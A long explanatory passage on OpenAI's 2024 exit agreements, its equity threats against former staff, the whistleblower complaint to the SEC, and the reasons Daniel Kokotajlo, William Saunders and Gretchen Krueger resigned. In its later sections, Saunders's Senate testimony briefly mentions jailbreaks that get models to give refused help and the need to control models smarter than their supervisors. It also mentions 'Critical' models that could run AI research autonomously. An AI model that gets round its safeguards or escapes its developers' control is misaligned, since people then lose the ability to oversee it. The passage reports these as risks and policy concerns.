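OpenAI's first defence was that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign their exit agreements. A spokesperson told Piper this after her article of 17 May appeared. People close to the company told her they understood the statement to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

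The claim about the past may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless. If nearly everyone signs, the company has almost nobody's equity to cancel. The claim about the future was new, at least on paper, because OpenAI's standard letter had told people they had to sign to keep their units.

On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He called it embarrassing and took responsibility, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that OpenAI had been correcting the paperwork for about a month and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

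Four days later, Vox published signature pages that made this harder to accept. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, which reduces a former employee's units to zero unless they sign a release. His name appears three times on the signature page because he signed for both the managing company and the unit holders. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested he did know.

The signatures prove that Altman approved a contract containing the provision he said he had not known about, but not that he had read the provision. It is one paragraph on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many such documents on their lawyers' advice. It also refers only to a general release of claims, so someone who read it would not have learned that OpenAI's release included a lifelong promise of silence. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's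 knowledge and received no direct answer.

The evidence about Jason Kwon is stronger. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told employees in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the team not noticing it sooner. But he had signed the standard exit letter as general counsel, and the letter states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. He may have signed the letters without thinking about that sentence, or he may have known about the condition and begun to see it as a problem only when someone objected. Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, also signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the releases, and their first paragraph named the vested units as the employee's only reward for signing.

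Vox also reported that the company could wipe out the vested units of anyone it fired. The corresponding clause in the Aestas agreement is narrower, applying only to people the company removes as unit holders on particular grounds. But one of those grounds is the company's good-faith judgment that keeping the person as a holder would be materially adverse to its interests, which would not have reassured a former employee thinking about speaking to a journalist.

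OpenAI retreated quickly once the documents were public. On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions about the agreements at a weekly staff meeting. The company told Vox it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from their promises. The next day it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

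OpenAI's release excluded agreements in which the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other, so Bloomberg wrote that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Those left out presumably had enough standing to negotiate their own terms. Some of the most senior former staff may therefore have remained bound after others were released, so their silence after May 2024 is still hard to interpret.

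### Whether Kokotajlo lost his equity

Early accounts suggested that Kokotajlo had lost his equity. He wrote on LessWrong about the equity he "gave up", and Piper reported on 17 May that he had surrendered what would probably have become a huge sum. simeon_c wrote in a later comment that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to return Kokotajlo's vested units.

The dates explain most of the difference. Kokotajlo left in April, and the Aestas agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release before their units fell to zero. Even if he had left on 1 April, his deadline would have been 31 May. OpenAI promised on 23 May, before that deadline, that it would not cancel the units of people who had refused to sign.

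When he refused, he accepted the loss of his vested units, and the paperwork gave him every reason to think it would be permanent. But the company gave way in May, before the cancellation took effect, so it is more accurate to say that he kept the units than that he regained them. His case is therefore compatible with OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. His decision was no less a sacrifice, since he could not have known in April that the company would give way.

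### Who was allowed to sell

Former employees could benefit from keeping their units only if they could eventually sell them, and OpenAI's promises in May left open whether they could. Vox asked whether people who refused to sign would be excluded from tender offers. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which did not answer the question.

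The reply also fits poorly with later reports. Fortune (2024) wrote in December that earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part in them and had penalised those who joined competitors. The penalty mattered especially to safety researchers, because the other companies doing similar work were OpenAI's rivals.

In late May, one former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers and under what circumstances it might force former employees to sell at fair market value. In the correspondence, which he shared with CNBC (2024), he wrote that he and others could not yet feel safe from retaliation through their vested equity.

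OpenAI changed both policies in June, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2024). It promised to stop excluding former employees who worked for competitors and to treat them like other former staff. It also promised not to enforce any clause that forced people to sell at fair market value, and to revise its equity documents accordingly. Current employees would still come first if holders wanted to sell more units than investors had agreed to buy.

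The next sales were open to a wider group. Fortune wrote in its December article that even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he still owned. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each, according to HODL FM's summary of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report. By then, OpenAI was worth several times what it had been in early 2024. A former employee barred from selling would have missed out on far more money than anyone could have calculated when deciding whether to sign.

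### The complaint to the securities regulator and the letters from Congress

The dispute reached the US government in the summer of 2024, when one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. They followed it with a seven-page letter dated 1 July, which The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made public on 13 July. The whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took their concerns to federal regulators.

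The whistleblowers urged the SEC to investigate the old agreements and to check whether OpenAI's corrections went far enough, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* adds that they asked for a fine for every improper agreement. They also alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation.

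The 2024 exit release supports the allegation about compensation. Employees who signed it gave up any money they might receive from taking part in a government agency's investigation of OpenAI, such as the reward the SEC can pay to people whose information leads to a large penalty. The release gives much less support to the broader allegation that OpenAI barred staff from warning regulators, because it expressly allowed them to file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information. However, they had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly if an agency or court ordered them to disclose something, and that alone might have made an employee worried about retaliation hesitate. The complaint also covered OpenAI's employment agreements, so the exit release cannot show whether the whistleblowers were right overall.

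Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who had campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements for more than a decade, took up the complaint. His staff spoke to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. In his letter to Altman of 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of any new agreements. He also asked how often since 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He set a deadline of 15 August.

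Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, also raised the lifelong ban on criticism in a letter to Altman. Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote that departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticised the company. The old contracts did threaten this, but OpenAI had by then promised not to carry it out. Senator Chuck Grassley sought to change the law the following year with his AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and his office cited his own letter to Altman as background.

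## Why Daniel Kokotajlo left

Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, so he could criticise the company when most former colleagues could not, though he still could not disclose its confidential information. He explained his resignation several times between April and August 2024, usually in more detail than before.

### A forecaster who expected OpenAI to change

Kokotajlo writes on his LessWrong profile that he gave up a PhD in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid the worst outcomes of advanced technology. In 2022 he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress.

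In an earlier job, Kokotajlo had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. He brought the date forward as he saw how quickly AI was improving, and by June 2024 he thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027. He also thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He gave both figures in an interview with the New York Times, which the NZ Herald republished.

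When Kokotajlo joined, he did not think OpenAI was doing enough about these dangers, but he hoped it would "invest much more in safety research as our systems became more capable", as he put it in a statement of 4 June 2024 that Mowshowitz reproduced. A company can put off this change for years without breaking a specific promise. That delay might be acceptable to someone who expects AGI in 2050, but Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of AGI within about three years. In that time, OpenAI would have had to hire researchers, run experiments and apply the results to its models.

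### How his explanation grew

In April Kokotajlo wrote on his profile that he had quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He was predicting how OpenAI would behave, not accusing it of past misconduct. He gave his team the same reason more urgently in a farewell email. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, and he worried that the company was rushing ahead and rationalising its actions. He sent the email before Sutskever and Leike resigned and before Vox exposed the exit agreements, so his reason did not come from the controversy that followed.

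In May Kokotajlo told Vox that he had joined OpenAI with "substantial hope" that it would act more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. But it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen", he said in a remark The Decoder also quoted, and he gradually lost trust in the company's leaders. He could have known his colleagues' views from talking to them, but he named none of them and gave no example of an irresponsible decision.

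Kokotajlo was more direct in his statement of 4 June, writing that OpenAI "never made this pivot" to safety research and that people began resigning when they realised it. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", by which he meant spending more time and resources guarding against AI's risks instead of charging ahead with better models. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed.

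Kokotajlo took part in that conversation, so his account of it is better evidence than his general impressions of the leadership. Mowshowitz saw the exchange as typical of Altman, who in his view tells people what they want to hear. But Altman may have agreed with Kokotajlo and thought the company was already acting on the advice. OpenAI announced the superalignment team and its 20% compute pledge in July 2023, and Kokotajlo did not say whether he spoke to Altman before or after that. Later reports that the team never received the promised compute fit Kokotajlo's complaint, since an unkept pledge would not have been much of a pivot.

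### What he said about OpenAI's culture

Kokotajlo made his most detailed criticisms in August, in an interview with Goldman for *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He said he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and that the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". But he stayed for about five more months, so the crisis seems to have settled his opinion of the company well before he acted on it.

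He also said it felt as though Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been "consolidating power" since the crisis, though he admitted that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes. This badly weakens the claim, because a governance researcher could see little of how OpenAI's leaders shared power. Public events support the part about Altman. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him were gone, and he had regained his board seat. The claim fits Brockman less well, since he had recently begun an extended leave when Kokotajlo gave the interview.

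Kokotajlo was much better placed to comment on publishing, because governance researchers like him wrote papers on the risks of AGI. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish such research, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He named no paper that the company had blocked or changed, but Brundage also came to find OpenAI's limits on publishing too restrictive.

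Some evidence, however, suggests that OpenAI staff could discuss AI risk publicly. While working there, Kokotajlo posted on LessWrong about a paper on measuring situational awareness in language models and, in February 2024, a proposal for testing their self-awareness. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in June that staff who cared about AGI risk had always been free to discuss it in public. He said the heads of the AI companies had supported this, as long as nobody shared confidential information.

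Achiam and Kokotajlo could both be right. A company might tolerate an employee's forum posts about AI takeover but hesitate to put its own name on a paper that could alarm customers or encourage regulation. A chilling effect is also hard to document, because researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that people who focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". He had left four months earlier, so he presumably relied on friends who still worked there for anything recent. He acknowledged that some former members of the superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI had also formed a safety and security committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Safety work therefore continued, but to judge whether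 the people doing it had lost influence, an outsider would need to know what they had advised and whether executives had listened.

Kokotajlo suggested how safety staff could lose influence without anyone intending it. Majority opinion and staff incentives both affect which views seem reasonable inside a company. Employees of a leading AI company will tend to conclude that humanity benefits if their company wins the race to AGI, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Groups who worry about AI can fall into groupthink too, and critics of the safety community often say that they have. Kokotajlo, at least, was acting against his financial incentives, since he had been ready to give up most of his net worth.

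An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate" about risk. The reply did not address publishing, lobbying or the treatment of safety staff.

### The 2022 plan and the California bill

Kokotajlo's harshest word was "betrayal", which he qualified with "in some sense". He was referring to a 2022 plan involving OpenAI and other AI companies. The companies would first evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, then voluntarily commit to certain responses if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Lawmakers would then use the results as a template for legislation, so that less careful companies would have to follow the same rules.

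In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he was disappointed but not surprised by the company's position. He and William Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith".

The companies had carried out some of the plan's voluntary part. In an account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to define capability thresholds, which trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. It added that OpenAI was working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". Kokotajlo's complaint was therefore mainly about the last step, when voluntary rules were supposed to become law.

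It is hard to call this a betrayal without knowing who had agreed to the plan. Kokotajlo spoke of the plan "that we had", which could mean an official company position or an understanding among governance staff. He would have known what his own group intended, but the executives may never have committed to supporting legislation, let alone this bill. A company can also want regulation but think a particular bill is bad. The bill's critics included the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who objected that such laws would stifle innovation and punish model developers instead of addressing how people use the models. OpenAI's opposition to the bill is on the public record, but Kokotajlo inferred that the company had acted in bad faith.

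### Microsoft's test of Bing in India

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave one example that outsiders could check. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In 2022, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4.

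Kokotajlo said he had heard from others that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval, though he did not claim to have seen the board's records. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed the story, saying the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) called the Bing story Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" and noted Microsoft's denial, but added that confidentiality agreements might explain why the former employees' charges felt so thin.

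Reports from early 2023 had already revealed the test. Semafor reported that February that Microsoft said it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had complained of hostile replies from the chatbot months before its public launch. Neither report established which model was answering users in India in 2022. Microsoft could have used GPT-4 by then, because OpenAI had shared its next model with the Bing team that summer. Another Fortune article (2023) reported that Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, but that period began only after the public launch.

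Microsoft later withdrew its denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The article says the confirmation came after 7 April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It does not quote Microsoft's statement, so the timing and exact wording of the reversal are uncertain.

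The New Yorker's investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board and ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI advising against it. Perhaps the advice came from less senior staff, or "leadership" here means the nonprofit's directors.

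Kokotajlo therefore appears to have been right that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval. His claim that the safety board then did nothing is less certain. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about integrating its early model, which could give inaccurate or bizarre answers, into Bing. Someone at OpenAI had evidently objected, but Microsoft launched the product anyway. Shaw may also have been right that a review body approved the 2023 launch, which would not contradict the account of an unapproved test the year before.

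Microsoft could argue that a limited trial did not count as a release and needed no approval. But it has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, so it could hardly claim that no review process existed yet.

The incident is still a small part of the case against OpenAI. Microsoft skipped the review, and the known result was a chatbot that was rude to some users. It happened about two years before Kokotajlo resigned, so it cannot have been what finally made him leave. It matters because the companies had a written procedure, following it would have taken little effort, and nobody seems to have faced consequences when Microsoft ignored it. Kokotajlo feared that they would be even less likely to follow such a procedure when a delay could lose them the lead in a race to AGI. One incident makes that fear reasonable, but he would have needed more examples to show that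 safety procedures rarely slowed anything down.

### How much depends on his forecasts

Many AI researchers rejected the assumptions behind Kokotajlo's decision. Ng, Li and LeCun thought that AGI was still decades away and that the safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity, according to Goldman. If they were right, Kokotajlo was mistaken about how soon AGI would arrive, and OpenAI had plenty of time to increase its safety research.

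Some of his claims do not depend on when AGI arrives, including that Microsoft lacked approval for its test and that lobbyists influenced what researchers published. His overall judgment that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly depends much more on his forecasts. A person who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and could do so within a few years, will find almost any company that builds it reckless.

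Kokotajlo anticipated this objection in his June statement, writing that reasonable people could disagree about whether AGI would come soon, but that it seemed foolish "to put so few resources into preparing". Someone far less worried than he was, who gave AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2027, might still want a company trying to build it to prepare for that possibility.

OpenAI also could not easily dismiss his forecasts as eccentric, because it had announced in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive within the decade. Aschenbrenner says the company objected when he shared a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that many people at the leading AI companies expected events much like those in his scenarios. He and OpenAI's leaders may therefore have disagreed more about what the company should do before AGI arrived than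 about when it would arrive.

He has since moved his AGI forecast later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he founded after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies reach AGI in 2027. His own median estimate was already 2028 while he was writing it, and later moved to 2029. He told 80,000 Hours that the main reason was an improved forecasting model. He also cited a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants while believing the tools had sped them up, which made him doubt the more enthusiastic reports from inside AI companies. He gave AGI an 80% to 90% chance of arriving within roughly ten years. If these later estimates are right, OpenAI had about two more years to prepare than he thought when he resigned, so its failure to change course by April 2024 is somewhat less alarming.

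### How he came to see the decision

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that he did not regret joining OpenAI, where he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference, but that he regretted staying so long. He said he had been thinking about leaving before the board crisis and "in retrospect, I should have just done it".

His criticism extended beyond OpenAI. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that a democratically accountable body should oversee AGI development, instead of a few private companies racing each other in secret. Later that year he told TIME that a "sane civilization" would not build such powerful technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe. He also worried about how much power AGI would give whoever controlled it.

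By 2025 he had a more detailed criticism of the companies' plans. He told 80,000 Hours that a significant group of their employees hoped to win the race and then use part of their lead to make the technology safe. He disagreed with this strategy and wanted domestic regulation combined with international agreements that each country could verify. He also wanted companies to tell the public about new capabilities and warning signs. If a company fully automated its AI research, he said, it would be unacceptable for the public to find out six months later.

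The 2022 plan had relied on companies to make voluntary commitments first and on governments to follow their example. In 2025 Kokotajlo was asking governments to go first, because he thought competition gave every company a reason to hurry and to hide its problems. He has since added his job as executive director of the AI Futures Project to his LessWrong profile, where he still attributes his resignation to losing confidence in how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI.

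## Why William Saunders and Gretchen Krueger left

William Saunders resigned about two months before Kokotajlo but did not fully explain why until August and September 2024. Gretchen Krueger explained her resignation in one thread on 22 May, and she complained about a wider range of problems than either man did.

### Saunders's three years on alignment

Saunders worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, first on the alignment team and then on the superalignment team that succeeded it. According to his forum profile (William_S), he began with scalable oversight, helping to develop models that write critiques of other models' output.

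He then turned an idea from Nick Cammarata, another OpenAI researcher, into a method for explaining what happens inside a language model. A model contains too many features, patterns of internal activity that respond to something in the text, for people to study them all by hand. The researchers showed a second model passages in which a feature was strongly active and asked it to guess in plain English what the feature responded to. To test the guess, they had a model use it to predict where the feature would be active in other text, then compared the prediction with the real activity.

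Saunders managed a team of four that studied how features behave in context. Their work led to the "transformer debugger", an open-source tool that helps researchers trace why a model produced one word rather than another.

Saunders knew the superalignment team's research firsthand, and as an engineer he could see some of OpenAI's security from the inside. He was not an executive, so he was less able to explain why the leadership made particular decisions.

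### From "no comment" to the Titanic

Saunders announced his resignation in early May 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreement forbade criticism of the company. He described his projects but answered "no comment" to questions about his reasons for leaving. A month later he signed the Right to Warn letter and appeared on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. According to the description of the episode, *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety*, he had quit over "systemic issues" at OpenAI.

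OpenAI replied to the letter but not to Saunders individually. It told the New York Post (2024) that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". A spokesperson said the company had a proven record of withholding products until the necessary safeguards were in place.

Saunders gave another explanation in July, on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast. He said he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," he said, as Tangermann quotes him in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

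Apollo and the Titanic were both ambitious engineering projects that ran into disaster, and Saunders was interested in how their builders had prepared for something to go wrong. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, the crew survived by moving into the lunar module, which had its own oxygen, power and engine. Saunders credited this kind of redundancy and NASA's ability to adapt for bringing everyone home. The Titanic, which people called unsinkable, had too few lifeboats for everyone on board, even though its owners had met the safety regulations of the time. That fits Saunders's later argument that American law did not prevent companies from releasing dangerous AI.

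According to Benzinga's account of the interview, a "lifeboat" for an AI company might mean delaying a new language model while researchers study the harm it could do. Saunders feared that OpenAI was relying too heavily on its existing safety measures and research, which might work well on current models but fail on a more capable one. The company would then need something to fall back on. Windows Central quoted his complaint that when OpenAI released things, "their priorities are more like a product company".

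Apollo is an awkward model of safety, because three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire in 1967. When Business Insider raised the programme's safety failures with Saunders, he replied by email that nobody could develop AGI, or any new technology, with zero risk. He wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps" to prevent the risks. This is fair, but it doesn't settle which steps are reasonable. Outsiders can't check whether an AI company has prepared enough as easily as anyone could have counted the Titanic's lifeboats before it sailed. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Benzinga's request for comment.

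### The argument over "Critical" models

In his essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, published on 30 August 2024, Saunders wrote that he had noticed warning signs in how OpenAI's leadership made decisions about current models. He proposed ideas to people in power and felt ignored, though he did not say what he had proposed or to whom.

His most specific story is about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for measuring severe risks from its models. It covered cyberattacks, persuasion, AI systems acting autonomously, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI reserved its highest rating, "Critical", for models that could endanger all of humanity. A model might get this rating if it could help someone create a disease that could kill millions, or if it could do AI research autonomously and set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

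Saunders was disturbed that the first draft had no rule on whether OpenAI could release a model it knew to be Critical. As he remembers the discussion, a senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to deploy one. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI might knowingly put the world at risk if it thought doing so was right.

The executive may have had a serious case in mind, such as releasing a dangerous model to defend against a worse one, but Saunders was concerned about who would make that judgment. He and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to withholding any model rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI agreed, and Saunders gives it some credit for that. Safety staff could therefore still change an important policy in late 2023.

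Saunders remained uncomfortable because the chief executive was the main judge of whether a model was safe enough to deploy. A Safety Advisory Group would advise the chief executive, who could overrule it, and the company had no clear plan for involving outsiders. After the crisis of November 2023, he no longer trusted the old board's ability to govern or the leadership's good faith.

Saunders had planned to leave "mostly" quietly, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. When he left, OpenAI gave him its exit agreement, which he says broke his trust completely. The agreement came too late to be a reason for his resignation, but it helps explain why he became such a public critic.

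Saunders also saw a connection between the exit agreement and the new safety procedure. In his view, OpenAI could fire a member of the Safety Advisory Group who objected to a release, then use that person's equity to pressure them into silence, and the public might never learn of the objection. He wrote that the agreement would also stop the adviser from discussing the dispute with the government. That claim seems overstated, because the 2024 exit release expressly allowed former staff to give information to government agencies.

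Saunders said that by the time he wrote the essay, many or all of the people who had argued against releasing Critical models had left OpenAI. The company had also removed the head of its Preparedness team from that job, for reasons he found unclear. He thought this probably weakened the team that was supposed to apply the framework.

### His principles for a race

Saunders looked for guidance in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He imagined joining it to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, then watching his own side use it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He hoped he would have resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. People inside such a project may be biased or misinformed, so Saunders wanted rules that would still work well if their judgment was wrong.

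The first of Saunders's eight proposed principles is to seek the broadest legitimate authority for a dangerous decision, which at a minimum means involving people who do not stand to gain from it. He was also wary of safety researchers' judgment, because he thought people who have spent years making something safe find it hard to think critically about how it could fail.

Saunders's second principle forbids imposing serious risks on other people without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. If the estimated benefits of a release are 1.1 times its harms, overestimating the benefits by 10% eliminates the net benefit. He suggested that a ratio of ten to one might justify the risk if the developers were confident they had not made a tenfold error. Independent reviewers would have to check the calculation.

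He ranked the kinds of evidence a company might offer that a model is safe:

- A mathematical proof that the danger is impossible would be best, but Saunders thinks nobody can produce one for AI.
- Somewhat more realistic is a detailed safety argument that scientists broadly accept, supported by tests.
- Extensive tests that look for dangerous abilities and fail to find them are weaker, because the testers may have missed something.
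- Finding a dangerous behaviour and patching only that behaviour is "unacceptably perilous" when the risk is catastrophic. Developers who do not understand the cause cannot know how many similar problems remain.
- At the bottom are "vibes", meaning that people have tried the model a little and feel that it is probably safe.

Four of the other principles concern racing. By Saunders's definition, a company is racing if it does something that would otherwise be bad, in the belief that the world is better off if it wins. Suppose one company skips a month of testing to stay ahead of a less careful rival. The decision makes sense only if the rival is close behind, would behave worse, and cannot be persuaded to slow down too. Saunders therefore wanted companies to keep accurate information about their competitors, compare the danger of losing with the danger of racing, seriously try alternatives,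 and write down in advance when they would stop.

Saunders did not expect a company to shut down if it decided to stop racing. He thought it could work on products and reliability instead of trying to make its models more intelligent. He saw no serious attempt at OpenAI to follow the principles on racing, although he later added that the company had tried one alternative without success. He considered the Charter's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI mostly unrealistic.

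The last two principles are to avoid giving power to people nobody can hold accountable, and to notice when one can no longer uphold one's principles. Warning signs include having information withheld and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. Saunders thought the safest default in that position was to leave, as he had done.

He extended these arguments to Anthropic, criticising it for getting California's SB 1047 amended to remove a planned state body that might have brought technical expertise into government. He conceded that the body might have worked badly, and he saw some good faith in Anthropic's later judgment that companies could comply with the amended bill. He wrote that he intended to help build expertise in government or civil society instead of joining another AI company.

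The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus interviewed Saunders shortly before the essay appeared. Saunders told him he was worried that one person at the top of a company could make a decision affecting all of humanity. He said that current AI was not especially frightening and that he was not warning about a particular product OpenAI was about to release. In *Scoop*, Marcus shared Saunders's worry about one person having that much power, but not his view that AGI might plausibly arrive within a few years.

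### What he told the Senate

Saunders testified on 17 September 2024 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside former OpenAI director Helen Toner and former employees of Google and Meta. He said he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) also alleges that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

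He did not allege that anyone had done so. But the weakness would have made the espionage that Aschenbrenner feared easier, because a foreign government would have needed to recruit or trick only one of those engineers to get the models. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, Saunders blamed the company's goal of "maintaining research velocity". He said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they would slow its researchers or give them extra work.

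Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the methods used to test for dangerous capabilities, but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He told the senators that the company would often promise customers a release date and then decide how much safety work to do before it, and that office politics influenced that decision.

Saunders warned that rushed tests could miss a dangerous ability. He pointed to o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, which could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The example partly favours OpenAI, because the company's own tests had found the ability. Saunders did not name a model whose testing had been cut short to meet a release date. Toner suggested a possible case, GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event. She said people inside the company had raised concerns that it could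 not fully carry out its safety commitments before the launch. She had left the board months earlier and was relying on public reports.

Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, read out an assurance Altman had given senators the year before, that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it. Toner answered that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Saunders's allegation is compatible with Altman's assurance because a company can test every model and still give its testers too little time.

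Leike had been Saunders's manager, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked about Leike's warning that OpenAI was not on course to solve its safety problems. Saunders explained what the company would have to do before it could handle a model capable of helping novices make biological weapons:

1. It would have to secure the model against theft before finding out everything the model could do.
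2. It would then have to prevent "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give help its developers have trained it to refuse. Every AI system at the time was vulnerable to them.
3. Eventually it would need ways to control models that might be smarter than the people supervising them.

Saunders thought someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. When Blumenthal invited the witnesses to make predictions, Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. He said it would probably take longer, but that many people at OpenAI talked about similar possibilities.

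This forecast is much weaker than Kokotajlo's even odds of AGI by 2027, but Saunders told the senators he hadn't felt comfortable working for an organisation that would not take the possibility seriously.

Saunders asked for independent tests before and after a model's release, an independent oversight body, and a clear government contact for worried employees. He also wanted whistleblower protection to cover serious risks to society even when the company had broken no law. He predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but he and others who had resigned doubted that it would be ready in time. He considered voluntary safety frameworks a start, but thought a company could still abandon one if it had spent billions of dollars on a model and had not finished the safety tests.

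### Krueger's wider concerns

Krueger worked on OpenAI's Policy Research team under Miles Brundage. She had previously worked for New York City's economic development corporation and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, according to *Gretchen Krueger*, a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, with which she is now affiliated.

In 2020 Krueger and Brundage co-wrote the report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* with researchers from many universities, companies and nonprofits. It argued that published ethical principles were not enough, because outsiders also needed ways to check what AI developers claimed about their systems. It recommended independent audits, rewards for people who discover bias or safety problems, and shared records of AI incidents. So when she resigned, Krueger had been thinking for at least four years about how to hold AI companies accountable.

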